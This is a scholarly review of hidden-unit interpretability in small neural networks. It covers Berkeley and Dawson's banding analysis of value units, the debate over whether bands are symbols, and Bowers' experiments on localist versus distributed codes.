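In *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995) trained a network of value units on logic problems devised by Bechtel and Abrahamsen. Each problem is a short argument, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B". The first premise joins two letters with "if … then", "or" or "not both … and". The second premise and the conclusion have one letter each. The letters come from a set of four, and any letter can have a "not" in front of it. The network had 14 input units, ten hidden units and three output units, and it learned to classify 576 problems by argument type and validity.

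Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, describes a five-step method of analysis. The analyst first trains the network, then freezes its weights, presents every training pattern again and records each hidden unit's activation. The third step is to draw a jittered density plot for each unit, with one dot per pattern placed along a horizontal scale of activation. The dots have random heights only so that they don't cover each other. With value units, they often gather into separate vertical bands. The fourth step, which Berkeley regards as arguably the most crucial, is to mark these bands. The fifth is to look for each band's definite features, which are input properties shared by all the patterns in the band.

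A definite feature can be unary, meaning that an input unit has the same value for every pattern in the band, or binary, meaning that two input units are equal for every pattern or opposite for every pattern. In the logic network, input units 3 and 4 encode the connective, with 0 1 for "or", 1 1 for "if … then" and 1 0 for "not both". If unit 3 is off and unit 4 is on throughout a band, those are two unary features, and the connective is always "or". If the band shows only that the two units are always opposite, that is one binary feature, and the connective may be "or" or "not both" but never "if … then". Binary features can also express relations, such as two letters being the same because their input units always match.

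A density plot covers the whole range of a unit's activation, so a few striking examples at the top are much less likely to mislead readers. The search for definite features is more one-sided because it guarantees precision without measuring recall. Every pattern in a band has the band's definite features, so their precision is 100 per cent by definition, but patterns with the same features may also lie in other bands.

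### The connective unit and a less tidy one

Hidden unit 8 of the logic network has three clearly separate bands.

| Band of unit 8 | Problems | Mean activation | Input units 3 and 4 | Connective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | 0, 1 | or |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | 1, 1 | if … then |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | 1, 0 | not both … and |

The three bands include all 576 problems, and each connective appears in only one band, so precision and recall are both 100 per cent. This is far cleaner than anything in the published account of NETtalk. Someone who looked only at the problems that activate unit 8 most would have called it a "not both" detector and missed that its lower activations distinguish the other two connectives.

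In a separate essay, *Connectionism Reconsidered*, Berkeley points out that one could know in advance that the network would have to take account of the connective, because no one can judge these arguments without it. That is true of the hidden layer as a whole, but the ten units could have divided the task in many ways, so it was not certain beforehand that one unit would represent the connective so clearly.

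The rest of the network may not use all three bands, because the means of bands A and B are only 0.08 apart. Piercey and Dawson (1999), in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, counted the outputs of a similar network as correct if they reached 0.9 when they should be on and fell to 0.1 when they should be off. A value unit's summed input has to change by at least 0.67 to move its output between these levels. By itself, a difference of 0.08 in unit 8 could cause that change only through a weight of about 8, whereas the gap between bands B and C would need a weight of only about 1. Other hidden units may respond to the connective too, so the small difference could still contribute. Setting unit 8 to 0.11 on the "or" problems and observing the outputs would show how much the difference matters.

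Berkeley did not consider unit 8 typical, and his second example, unit 3, is harder to label. Its largest band contains 456 problems with a median activation of 0.00 and has no definite features. Band C contains 86 problems at about 0.99. In all of them, the conclusion has the same letter as the first half of the first premise, and the second premise has the same letter as the second half of the first premise. "If A then C; not C; therefore not A" has this shape. Band B contains 12 problems at about 0.81. They have the same shape, but their connective is "or", their first letter is negated, and their second premise and conclusion are not. No argument with all these properties is valid. The three counts add up to 554, not 576, so either one of Berkeley's figures is wrong or 22 problems fell outside every band.

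Unit 3 illustrates the gap between precision and recall. All 12 problems in band B also fit the description of band C, so the description's precision is at most 88 per cent (86 of 98 problems), and it would be lower if any of the 456 problems in band A also fit.

According to the 1995 paper, almost all the bands in the network had interpretations, but Berkeley found it much less straightforward to label many of the units as a whole, because their properties differed so much from one band to the next. The network is therefore only weak evidence against the claim that most hidden units have no single interpretation, although unit 8 is a strong counterexample to the claim that none do. The evidence for unit 8 comes only from the training set, which contained fewer than 5 per cent of the 12,288 possible problems (four letters, with or without a "not", in four places, with three connectives).

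### A rule for modus ponens

Modus ponens is the rule that concludes Q from "if P then Q" and P. Every valid modus ponens problem in the training set put the ten hidden units into the same combination of bands. Berkeley lists units 2, 7 and 8 in band B and the other seven in band A, though a sentence explaining the list also puts unit 1 in band B, probably by mistake. Together, the definite features of these bands give a rule, which Berkeley compared with the textbook version.

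| Condition | Textbook rule | Network's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The connective is "if … then" | Yes | Yes |
| The second premise repeats the first letter | Yes | Yes |
| The conclusion repeats the second letter | Yes | Yes |
| The second premise has a "not" exactly when the first letter does | Yes | Yes |
| The conclusion has a "not" exactly when the second letter does | Yes | No |

Berkeley called the missing condition a minor difference and attributed it to the restricted training set, which could be classified correctly without it. The difference matters logically, however, because a network that followed this rule would accept "If A then B; A; therefore not B", which concludes the opposite of what follows. The network had learned a simpler rule that agrees with modus ponens on the 576 training problems.

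Berkeley's finding also shows only that all valid modus ponens problems share the combination of bands, whereas a rule requires that no other problem shares it. If an invalid argument produced the same ten bands, the network would have to distinguish it by differences within a band, and the list of definite features would omit information the network uses.

The comparison fits the claim that units affect behaviour only jointly. Activity in band B of unit 8 indicates only that the problem is one of 192 "if … then" problems, valid and invalid, so other units must supply the remaining conditions. In *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations*, Dawson, Medler and Berkeley (1997) wrote that the internal structure such analyses can reveal has "a very classical appearance", although they later disagreed about whether interpretable bands are symbols.

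### Mushrooms that activate nothing

Dawson and Medler applied the method to a larger set of inputs, 8,124 descriptions of 23 kinds of mushroom. Each description listed 21 features, such as smell, gill size and spore colour. Of the 8,124, 4,208 were edible, and the rest were poisonous or of unknown edibility. The network had only four hidden value units and one output unit, which was meant to turn on for edible mushrooms. After 108 passes through the data, the network classified all 8,124 correctly.

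All four hidden units had distinct bands. Unit 1 was in its higher bands only for mushrooms with a foul smell, which is enough to identify them as poisonous. Unit 3 was strongly active for inedible mushrooms with a particular combination of gills, stalk, veil and spores. Unit 0 responded strongly to certain edible mushrooms, many of which smelled of almond or anise. Unit 2 did not separate edible from poisonous mushrooms, and most of those that activated it strongly had free gills, one ring and no bruises.

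The network recognised most edible mushrooms by the lack of any such response. For 4,064 of them, or 96.6 per cent, all four hidden units were in band A, the band of low activity. Three of the units mainly detected signs of poison, so low activity in all four together indicated that a mushroom was edible. No single hidden unit responded strongly to edible mushrooms in general, although the network classified every one of them correctly.

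The remaining 144 edible mushrooms did activate unit 2 strongly. Dawson and Medler found that the network classified them by combining unit 2 with unit 0. Band K of unit 2, for example, contains poisonous mushrooms that smell foul or musty and edible ones that smell of almond or anise. A mushroom in band K of unit 2 is edible if it is also in band D of unit 0. Three such combinations accounted for 48 mushrooms each. The band letters that Dawson and Medler mention imply at least 396 possible combinations of bands across the four units, and the 4,208 edible mushrooms fell into four of them.

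Unit 1 comes closer than any unit so far to determining the answer alone, since its higher bands always indicated poison. Unit 2 also has describable bands, but its high activity is ambiguous unless unit 0's activity is known. Both readings come from recorded activations, so they show only which combinations went with which answers. Silencing unit 0 and checking whether the network then misclassified those 144 mushrooms would test the reading of unit 2 directly.

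The mushroom network also shows a problem with definite features, which is that they can be very detailed. Dawson and Medler's description of band H of unit 2 lists free gills, narrow gills, a tapering stalk, a smooth or silky stalk surface, pink or white stalk colour, a white veil and one ring. It also lists conditions on smell, gill spacing, ring type and spore colour, which differ between bruised and unbruised mushrooms. They say this amount of detail is typical.

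Much of it may have nothing to do with the unit. The 8,124 descriptions come from only 23 kinds of mushroom, an average of about 350 each. If a band contains only one or two kinds, every property of those kinds becomes a definite feature of the band, including properties to which the unit gives no weight. A unit that depends on two features can therefore produce a long list of them. Changing one input at a time, such as the colour of the veil, and checking whether the mushroom leaves its band would show which properties affect the unit.

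### Properties that definite features cannot express

The search also misses any regularity that needs three or more input units to describe, because it considers units only one at a time and in pairs. Suppose that in every pattern of a band, an odd number of three input units are on. No single unit has a constant value and no pair is always equal or always opposite, so the band has no definite features, although a simple rule describes it exactly.

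Berkeley and colleagues found that bands without definite features commonly arose near zero, and concluded that these bands hold the patterns to which the unit's other bands are not sensitive. The Gaussian activation function may also contribute, because summed inputs far above and far below µ both give an activation of nearly zero. A band there can therefore contain patterns that affect the unit in opposite ways.

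*Classifying Extended Tetrachords*, another chapter of Dawson's book, describes a clear case. Its network learned to name 12 types of four-note chord from their notes. The network had 12 input units (one for each note of the octave), seven hidden value units and 12 output units, and its training set had 144 chords. The 12 notes fall into two sets of six, in which neighbours are a whole tone apart. Hidden unit 1 had positive weights from one set and negative weights from the other, and its µ was −0.01, so it was on only when the weights from a chord's notes cancelled out.

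The unit had three bands. Band C contained 72 chords with activations of 0.99 or more, each with two notes from each set, which nearly cancel. Band B contained 48 chords that cancel less well and gave activations between 0.11 and 0.20. Band A contained 24 chords with zero activation, each with all four notes from the same set. Half of these would push the unit strongly up and half strongly down. No note appears in all 24 chords, none is missing from all of them, and no two notes are always equal or always opposite, so a search for definite features would find none. Dawson found what the chords in band A have in common by looking at the weights.

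A count of how many bands match the task's categories is available for this later network, but is mostly missing from the early studies. Only four of the network's 31 bands contained a single type of chord, and many contained six or more. The network named chords correctly by combining bands. In the chapter's example, a chord produced activations of 0.14, 0.02, 0.01, 0.99, 0.32, 0.05 and 0.00 in the seven units. The added ninth is the only type of chord that occurs in all seven of the corresponding bands. Two of the bands are enough to identify it, because unit 1's band contains four types, unit 3's contains six, and the added ninth is the only type they share. This is coarse coding, the scheme of overlapping zones that Hinton and colleagues described in 1986.

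Almost none of the hidden units' bands stand for types of chord. But unit 1 can be described exactly in terms of whole tones. A musician can understand that description, although the output units encode something else. Unit 1 is interpretable, and its meaning is of the fine-grained kind that Smolensky expected.

### Did banding depend on the value unit?

All the bands described so far come from value units. Berkeley and colleagues also examined networks with sigmoid units but, as Dawson and Medler report, did not find banding typical of them. This limits what the method can show about hidden units in general, because nearly everyone else used sigmoid units.

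A sigmoid might hide bands because it squeezes large summed inputs into a narrow range of activations. It rises steadily, so it still keeps inputs in order and does not give opposite extremes similar activations. Two groups of patterns with summed inputs 4 and 6 above θ are easy to tell apart, but their activations are 0.98 and 1.00, and with some scatter they would look like a single band. Plotting the summed input instead of the activation avoids this. Cengiz Gunay's analysis software offers density plots of either quantity, and histograms as an alternative to jittered dots, according to its manual, *Observing Hidden Unit Activations* (Gunay, 2000).

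In 2004, Berkeley and Gunay tried to extend banding analysis to sigmoid units. *Classifying Extended Tetrachords* cites their paper for the conclusion that banding may in some cases occur in other types of unit. Banding is therefore probably not exclusive to Gaussian units, but one cannot assume that an ordinary hidden layer will have it. Units can also be interpretable without banding. *Artificial Neural Networks and Music* accepts that sigmoid networks are sometimes easier to interpret, and none of the interpretations of Hinton's family-tree units relied on bands.

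The size of the networks is a more serious restriction. The examples here have four, seven and ten hidden units, and for the music networks Dawson looked for the smallest number that could learn each task, because smaller networks are easier to interpret. Bullinaria's results suggest that this choice matters a great deal, since a network with spare units can spread a job across more of them. The small size may also help explain why Dawson reports repeatedly finding similar internal structures in different networks trained on the same musical task, while Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not match units across their NETtalk networks. With seven units and a strict task, there may be only a few good solutions. Dawson bases his report on experience, including that of students who trained the networks in class, and gives no count of how often the structures recur.

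The method becomes laborious as the layer grows, because someone has to mark the bands of every unit. Gunay (2000), in *k-Means Clustering Analysis*, says that sorting the ranges by hand is impossible with many hidden units, and offers an automatic procedure that groups input patterns producing similar activations across the whole layer. This procedure can handle many more units, but standard k-means clustering uses straight-line distance, so, like the cluster analysis of NETtalk, it cannot pick out a readable unit.

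## Whether interpretable bands are symbols: Berkeley against Dawson and Piercey, 1997–2001

Berkeley and Dawson analysed the logic network together but later disagreed about what its bands are. In a 1997 talk, which became a journal article in 2000, Berkeley argued that the bands bring the activity of single hidden units close to what symbolic theories call symbols. Piercey and Dawson replied in 1999 that this conclusion was premature, and supported this with a network that had learned family trees.

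### Berkeley's argument

Smolensky had defined subsymbols by their relation to symbols. Berkeley reasoned that to find out what subsymbols are, one should analyse a network that has learned an unambiguously symbolic task. Logic problems are the standard example of such a task.

1. The activation of a single hidden unit is a subsymbol in Smolensky's sense.
2. The activations of hidden unit 8 in the logic network denote connectives, a different one for each of its three bands.
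3. Patterns that can denote something are symbols, on the definition of Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*.
4. Some subsymbols are therefore symbols, and the difference between the two may be smaller than people had supposed.

Berkeley made the conclusion depend on that definition of a symbol. In *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994) used a stricter definition that also requires "combinatorial power", roughly the ability to combine into larger structures. Berkeley accepted that under their definition, unit 8's activations are representations but not symbols. He declined to choose between the definitions, though he ended by suggesting that there is a prima facie case that connectionist networks are symbolic systems.

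Unit 8 fits only half of Smolensky's definition of a subsymbol. Its activation is the activity of a single unit, but it stands for the whole connective "if … then" rather than one small constituent of a representation of it. One could therefore conclude that unit 8 is not a subsymbol, and that Smolensky was wrong to expect no such units. That reading fits the evidence at least as well as Berkeley's, and it doesn't depend on any view about what symbols are.

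Berkeley also relied on a unit that he considered atypical. He assigned no meaning to activations in bands without definite features, such as the largest band of unit 3. His argument covers some activations of some units, which is enough to cast doubt on the claim about every unit, but not the claim about typical units.

### Two definitions of a symbol

Vera and Simon were answering researchers who held that everyday action, such as walking around obstacles, involves no symbols. Berkeley quotes their sentence "We call patterns symbols when they can designate or denote." In the surrounding pages, Vera and Simon add that a system must be able to compare two symbols and behave differently depending on whether they are alike, and to use a symbol to gain access to what it denotes, in order to affect that thing or be affected by it. A symbol therefore has to denote something for the system that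 uses it, not only for a researcher with a list of definite features.

This matters for unit 8 because the output units may barely distinguish its bands for "or" and "if … then". If they respond to both bands in the same way, unit 8 would have two symbols, not three, under Vera and Simon's own conditions.

Vera and Simon also require a symbol system to have a memory that stores symbols and relations that form them into structures. The logic network carries no activity over from one problem to the next. Unit 8 is therefore not enough to support Berkeley's closing suggestion that networks are symbolic systems, even under the definition that favours him.

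But Vera and Simon applied their definition generously. They counted Rodney Brooks's mobile robots, which turned sonar readings into forces and steered away from obstacles, as "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems". By that standard unit 8 qualifies, but so does almost any hidden unit that responds to something in the input and affects the output. Most interpretable units would therefore count as symbols without any evidence from density plots.

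Touretzky and Pomerleau objected to this breadth. Vera and Simon had classified ALVINN, a network that steers a vehicle, as a symbolic system. Piercey and Dawson quote the reply that its hidden units are "tuned filters" and that its internal features are not combinatorial. Touretzky (1993), in *The Hearts of Symbols*, had already defined symbols as things that combine to form systematic, combinatorial representations. His example of a system without symbols was a model by Regier that learned the words "above" and "into" from cartoon images. The model outputs 1 when the relationship a word names holds in the image, and Touretzky called it a tunable transducer.

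Unit 8 is a detector of the same kind. Touretzky accepted that a symbol in a trained network could be a cluster of points in a continuous space and did not have to be a fixed token, as in a traditional computer program. A band is such a cluster, along a single axis. But unit 8 lacks composition. The sentence "If A then (B or C)" contains two connectives, and a unit with one activation at a time cannot represent both or record which one is inside the other.

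### The kinship network

Piercey and Dawson argued against Berkeley that bands denoting a single thing are rare in other networks of value units, and that even where such bands occur, the network does not combine them by symbolic operations.

They illustrated both points with a variant of Hinton's family-tree task. Their network answers 312 questions, 52 about each of six families, all with the same tree. It has 21 input units, six hidden units and nine output units. Nine of the inputs describe a person: three give the family, one the sex, two the generation, and three distinguish people of the same sex and generation. The other 12 inputs each stand for one relationship, such as "father". The outputs describe the answer in the same nine-unit code used for the person in the question. The network learned all 312 answers after 2,734 passes through the questions.

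This code makes the hidden units less informative about learning than Hinton's were. Hinton's network had to learn nationality and generation, whereas Piercey and Dawson's receives family, sex and generation in its input, so a hidden unit that tracks family is passing on information the experimenters supplied.

The six hidden units have 38 bands between them. Nine of these contain questions about a single family, and band I of unit 5 contains all 12 questions about aunts and no others. Many of the others are mixtures, such as one that combines questions about one person's spouse with questions about another's parents. The largest band, with 240 questions, has no definite features.

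This supports Piercey and Dawson's statement that most bands do not stand for a single concept. The typical-unit claim, however, is about whole units, and three of the six can be described briefly. Unit 0 has one band for each family. Unit 4 separates three of the families from the rest. Unit 5 puts all 156 questions with a male answer in one band and spreads the questions with a female answer over the other eight. Units 1, 2 and 3 have no comparably short description. Three units out of six is hardly evidence for or against a claim about most hidden units.

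### Who is Victoria's father?

Victoria's code is female, generation 2, person 2. The code for her father, Christopher, is male, generation 1, person 1. The question "Who is Victoria's father?" produces the following bands in the four hidden units that do not depend on the family.

| Hidden unit | Band | Questions in band | What the questions ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 156 | Someone who is neither an aunt nor an uncle |
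| 2 | B | 12 | A parent of the female person 2 in generation 2 |
| 3 | D | 36 | A spouse of a person 2 in generation 1, or a parent of a person 2 in generation 2 |
| 5 | A | 156 | A male relative |

Piercey and Dawson say the bands of units 1 and 5 each pick out 156 different individuals, but the six families of 12 have only 72 members, and the figures count questions instead. The description of unit 1's band is also imprecise, because 288 of the 312 questions ask for neither an aunt nor an uncle, and the band contains only 54 per cent of those 288.

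No single band identifies Christopher. Unit 2's band fits both of Victoria's parents, and the bands of the other three units each fit more than two people. Only Christopher's position in the tree fits all four bands. Piercey and Dawson call this coarse coding.

However, two of the four bands are enough to identify Christopher. Unit 2 limits the answer to Victoria's parents, and unit 5 selects the man, so units 1 and 3 rule out nobody else. They may still matter, because the output units must receive the right weighted sum, not just enough information to identify him.

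The question "Who is Victoria's mother?" produces the same bands, except that unit 5 moves from band A to band H, and the answer changes to Penelope, the female person 1 of generation 1. This comes close to an experiment on unit 5, because the outputs depend only on the hidden activations. If the activations within each band are nearly equal, asking about the father but setting unit 5 to its value from the mother question should make the network answer "Penelope". Unit 5 would then control the sex of the answer by itself, but it couldn't identify either parent without unit 2. The joint-use claim predicts this for a unit with a readable meaning.

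### The two family units

Units 0 and 4 are better examples for Berkeley than any unit in the logic network except unit 8. Each of unit 0's six bands contains all 52 questions about one family and no other questions, so precision and recall are both 100 per cent. Unit 4 has separate bands for families 1, 5 and 6, and a band near zero for families 2, 3 and 4.

Piercey and Dawson argued that even these units work only together. They wrote that without unit 0, unit 4 would not produce the right family output for a question about family 5, although unit 4's activation means "Family 5". They inferred this from the network's structure and reported no ablation.

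One can prove something close to it without an ablation. Three output units encode the family as follows.

| Family | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output code | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 |

If unit 0 were the only hidden unit that varied with the family, the other units would add the same amount to an output unit's total for all six versions of a question. An output value unit has a single peak, so if two activations of unit 0 turned it on, every activation between them would too. The middle output unit has to be on for families 3 and 6, so if the activation for family 5 lay between theirs, the unit would come on for family 5 by mistake. Rearranging the bands wouldn't help, because any two of these three families share an output unit that must stay off for the third.

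Unit 0 therefore can't produce the family name on its own, even though its activation is enough to identify the family. Unit 4 can't either, because it doesn't distinguish families 2, 3 and 4. Unit 0 thus strongly supports the joint-use claim, while also refuting the every-unit claim for the questions this network can answer.

The proof does not establish Piercey and Dawson's example, because the effect of removing unit 0 on a question about family 5 depends on the remaining weights. An ablation could also mislead a researcher who tested only families 2, 3 and 4. Unit 4's activation is already near zero for those families, so silencing it would change almost nothing, and the researcher would conclude that the network didn't need it.

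In 2001 Dawson and Piercey published a longer reply that re-examined the logic network. They distinguished what a band designates to a researcher from what it designates to the network's output units, and they added lesion studies, which damage part of a network to see what fails. Berkeley later repeated the lesions and found that the effects came from the threshold function Dawson and Piercey had chosen. With a function much closer to the one in the original studies, the significant effects disappeared. The lesions are therefore weak evidence against Berkeley, but the distinction between the two kinds of designation doesn't depend on them, as the closeness of two of unit 8's bands illustrates.

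### Content and processing

The two sides agree on most of what the hidden units respond to, but they disagree about whether having the right content is enough to make something a symbol. Piercey and Dawson think it also matters what the network does with that content, and they accuse Berkeley of looking only at the content of the bands.

Smolensky's definition supports Dawson and Piercey, because it requires subsymbols to take part in numerical rather than symbolic computation. Berkeley quotes this condition near the start of his article, but his conclusion compares symbols and subsymbols only by what they denote. A symbolic program joins symbols into strings and takes the strings apart again, whereas the kinship network's output units add up weighted activations and apply a bell curve to the total. Piercey and Dawson cite a remark by Fodor and Pylyshyn that having a handle is not a constituent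 of the concept of a cup in the way that the word "Mary" is a constituent of the sentence "John loves Mary".

Berkeley could answer that Piercey and Dawson describe the output units as intersecting sets, and that "male, and a parent of Victoria" is a logical expression. Vera and Simon would presumably agree, since they held that a simple if-then rule can represent the link between a situation and an action. But if such rules can be written for any system that responds to its surroundings, writing them for this network is not evidence that it works symbolically.

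Piercey and Dawson also overstate the view they are defending when they say that calling a network subsymbolic means that its individual hidden units do not represent interpretable features. This is the every-unit claim, and their own family units are counterexamples. Smolensky made the weaker claim that the meanings of units lie below the level of consciously used concepts. Their network supports the joint-use claim, a part of Smolensky's view that the exchange does not undermine.

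Holyoak and Hummel (2000), in *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture*, treat the question of whether distributed networks contain symbols as a matter of terminology, and cite Vera and Simon's dispute with Touretzky and Pomerleau as an example. They prefer the broad definition of a symbol. They think the substantive question is whether a network's representations can combine systematically. Someone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", which requires keeping track of who has which role.

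The kinship network has a modest form of this structure, because two of its hidden units handle the family and the other four handle positions within the tree. In principle, it could combine any family with any position. Piercey and Dawson could have tested this by withholding some of the questions about family 5 during training and asking them afterward, but they trained the network on all 312 questions.

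## Networks that learn one unit per word: Bowers and the localist debate, 2009–2016

After the work on value units, the next strong claims about single hidden units concerned ordinary sigmoid networks and came out of a debate about the brain. In 2009 Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, argued that his colleagues had dismissed the "grandmother cell" too quickly. This is a hypothetical neuron that stands for one familiar thing, such as one's grandmother. Researchers had recorded cells that responded to one face or object out of many, and Bowers took these as support for localist models, in which each familiar word, face or object has its own unit.

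Plaut and McClelland replied in 2010 with *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*. McClelland had co-written the 1986 chapter that defined local and distributed representations, and much of the reply is about what those terms mean.

### What counts as a local code

Plaut and McClelland pointed out that a code is local only relative to some set of things. In an early model of reading by McClelland and Rumelhart, one layer has a unit for each letter in each position, and the next has a unit for each word. The letter layer is local for letters but distributed for words, because the word "time" turns on four letter units, each of which is also active for many other words.

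On the strictest definition, a local unit responds to only one item, but localists use weaker definitions. *Localist models in psychology* requires only that each familiar item have at least one unit that responds maximally to it. Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, allows a unit for "dog" to respond weakly to "log" and "fog", as long as strong activity in the unit can be read as "dog".

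Units can easily meet the "responds maximally" criterion by chance. If 200 units had random activations, each would still respond most to some word, and with a vocabulary of 30 words there is about a 97 per cent chance that every word would have at least one unit that responded most to it. A useful definition therefore also needs to specify how much stronger a unit's response to its top word must be than its response to any other word.

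Plaut and McClelland had a similar worry about the recordings. In one of the studies that Bowers cited, a single neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one face out of 27 and weakly to another. It might have responded to many other faces that the experimenters didn't show. Plaut and McClelland concluded that no one can establish that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on all possible things. Such exhaustive testing is feasible in a small artificial network but not in a brain.

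Their most general argument used the example of Bowers recognizing his breakfast toast. He has never seen that particular slice before, so he must be relying on earlier slices, and any unit involved must stand for a class of objects. But toast varies in its bread, browning and topping. However finely a localist divides toast into subclasses with their own units, some further difference will matter on some occasion, and the units will miss it. If every slice ever eaten has its own unit instead, recognizing a new slice depends on many units together, which is no longer a local code. This is a good argument against a system made only of local units, but it does not rule out a network that has a reliable toast unit and represents details such as butter elsewhere.

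### The superposition catastrophe

Bowers proposed that a network, or a brain, might use local codes because short-term memory has to hold several things at once. For example, a network with four hidden units might have to represent four words.

| Word or words held | Distributed code | Local code |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1000 |
| B | 0011 | 0100 |
| C | 1010 | 0010 |
| D | 0101 | 0001 |
| A and B | 1111 | 1100 |
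| C and D | 1111 | 0011 |

Either code works for one word at a time. If the network holds two words by adding their patterns, however, the distributed code gives 1111 both for A with B and for C with D, and nothing in the pattern reveals which pair produced it. This is the superposition catastrophe. (It is a different idea from the "superposition" of later work on language models, which means storing more features than there are units.)

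Each of the other four pairs in the example produces a unique pattern, such as 2110 for A with C. The problem gets worse when the network has to tell more combinations apart. A vocabulary of 30 words has 4,060 possible combinations of three words and about two million of seven. A vocabulary of 300 has about 40 trillion combinations of seven.

Giving every unit a clear meaning is not enough to prevent the superposition catastrophe. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, retells an example by Frank Rosenblatt in which one unit responds to triangles, another to squares, a third to anything in the upper half of the visual field and a fourth to anything in the lower half. A triangle above a square turns on all four, and so does a square above a triangle. The network cannot distinguish the two scenes because no unit responds to a particular shape in a particular place.

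### Networks that hold one word or several

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues tested whether this problem pushes networks towards local codes. As Martin describes it, their network had one hidden layer of 200 sigmoid units and was recurrent, meaning that the layer's previous activations fed back into it. The network received a list of words one at a time and then had to turn on the output units for all of them at once, so it did not have to reproduce their order.

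The words were three-letter strings from an artificial alphabet with ten first consonants, ten vowels (some were pairs such as "oo") and ten final consonants, which allows 1,000 words. One simulation used 30 of these words and the other used 300, with an output unit for each word. Each network trained on lists of a single length, either one, three, five or seven words.

The researchers measured a unit's selectivity by presenting single words to the trained network and recording the unit's activation for each. The unit's score for a letter is its lowest activation among words with that letter minus its highest activation among words without it. Its score for a word is its activation for that word minus its highest activation for any other word. For example, if a unit's highest activation is 0.8 and its second highest is 0.25, its score for the word that activates it most is 0.55. They called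 a unit localist if its score was above 0.5. They also counted units with the reverse pattern, which are less active for one item than for all others.

Any score above zero on this measure means that some threshold separates the two groups of words without error, so precision and recall are both 100 per cent on the words tested. Most of the units that people call detectors would fail this test.

With the 30-word vocabulary, the networks learned units for whole words, and more of them as the lists grew longer. The number of selective units also rose when the researchers made the inputs for different words overlap more, so that they were easier to confuse. In the hardest condition, with seven-word lists and heavily overlapping inputs, an average of 21 of the 30 words had their own unit.

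The larger vocabulary had more words than the network had hidden units. Units trained on it became selective for letters, and none became selective for a word.

| Length of training lists (300 words) | Lists recalled correctly | Letter-selective units out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 6 |
| 5 | 80% | 28 |
| 7 | 20% | 28 |

Nobody built these units in, and the network used the ordinary sigmoid activation function. Plaut and McClelland had long argued that modellers should let a network discover its representations, because what it discovers shows what works for the task. Bowers used this principle against them, arguing that local codes must therefore have advantages in some tasks. Plaut and McClelland had already allowed for this in their reply, which denied that their approach takes any position on how many units should represent a thing. The result counts against a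 cruder view, common among both supporters and critics of connectionism, that training with back-propagation always produces distributed codes.

The evidence for the word units is weaker than the evidence for the letter units. Martin reports that one word unit scored 0.9 for "gus", but that score is relative to 29 other words. A unit that responded to anything beginning with "gu" would get the same score unless another of the 30 words began that way. Plaut and McClelland raised the same objection about the face cell.

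### Letter units and new words

A follow-up by Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, tested all 1,000 possible words, which largely answers that complaint. They wanted to know whether networks with local codes can handle words they were not trained on. A standard argument for distributed codes is that they generalize well, because similar inputs produce similar patterns of activity.

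The networks again had 200 hidden units, but the output layer now had one unit per letter, and the networks had to recall the words in order. Some networks trained on single words, and others trained on lists of one to nine words.

| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Units selective above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 30 | 81% | 0 |
| Single words | 300 | 100% | 0 |
| Lists | 30 | Very poor | 0 |
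| Lists | 300 | Nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 |

The first two recall figures are for single new words. In the last condition, 33 units passed a looser threshold of 0.1. Across five repetitions, an average of 12.4 units passed the strict threshold and 23.8 passed the loose one, so the network in the table had unusually many selective units. No other condition produced any selective units.

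The third row is awkward for the idea that holding several words requires local codes. That network learned to recall lists of familiar words with no selective units, and got lists of six right half of the time. Bowers and colleagues think it learned to favour familiar words whenever a blend of patterns was ambiguous, which would also explain why it failed on new ones. With 300 words, too many familiar combinations fit each blend for this to work, and the network learned letter units instead. The explanation is plausible, but it means that networks can overcome the superposition catastrophe in at least two ways. The 2014 networks had learned word units with a vocabulary of the same size, but they also had an output unit for every word, which may have encouraged this.

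Letter units alone cannot solve the problem either. If the network held "ban" and "cot" using only letter units, the same six units would be active for "bat" and "con". To recall the right words in the right order, the network also needs information about which letters belong together, which must come from its other units or from graded differences in the letter units' activity. As in Rosenblatt's example, a code can be local for the parts even when it is distributed for the wholes they form.

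Bowers and colleagues did rule out one rival explanation, that hard tasks produce selective units whether or not they involve several words. They trained networks on single words with 100, 50, 25 and 10 hidden units. The smallest needed ten million training trials, yet no unit in any of the networks scored above 0.5. They also reran earlier memory models, both their own and other researchers'. Botvinick and Plaut had trained one of these on lists drawn from 999 syllables, and it could recall the one syllable left out of training. It had only 75 units, and 18 of them scored above 0.5, while a model that had failed on new letters had none above 0.5.

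### Did the network need its selective units?

In the follow-up, Bowers and colleagues ran an ablation study, silencing each of the 33 selective units in turn and testing the network on all 1,000 words, one at a time. Silencing a unit selective for a letter made the network fail, on average, on 25 per cent of the words containing that letter and on almost none of the others. This is good evidence that many of the units had a function specific to their letters.

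The effect varied widely around this average, though. Silencing one unit for "i", which scored only 0.42, made the network fail on every word with an "i" in it. Silencing another unit for "i", which had the highest score in the network at 0.99, had no effect. Among the units that came on for a letter, silencing the 14 most selective caused an average failure rate of about 16 per cent, while silencing the 15 less selective ones caused about 33 per cent, so ranking these units by selectivity would have been a badly misleading guide to which ones mattered.

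Bowers and colleagues say that silencing some units had no effect because other units coded for the same letter. They add that no serious defender of grandmother cells expects the loss of one cell to erase a word, because a brain would keep many copies of it. But silencing the only unit for "x", which had a score of 0.86, also made no difference, and they concede that the network had probably learned a distributed code for "x" as well. Martin goes further and takes the partial losses as a sign that the selective units were part of distributed representations all along. Both interpretations fit the joint-use claim, at least for most of these units.

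Four of the 33 units were off for one letter and on for everything else. The one that was off for "v" had a score of only −0.17, but silencing it ruined 97 per cent of the words without a "v", which makes "v" an odd label for the unit.

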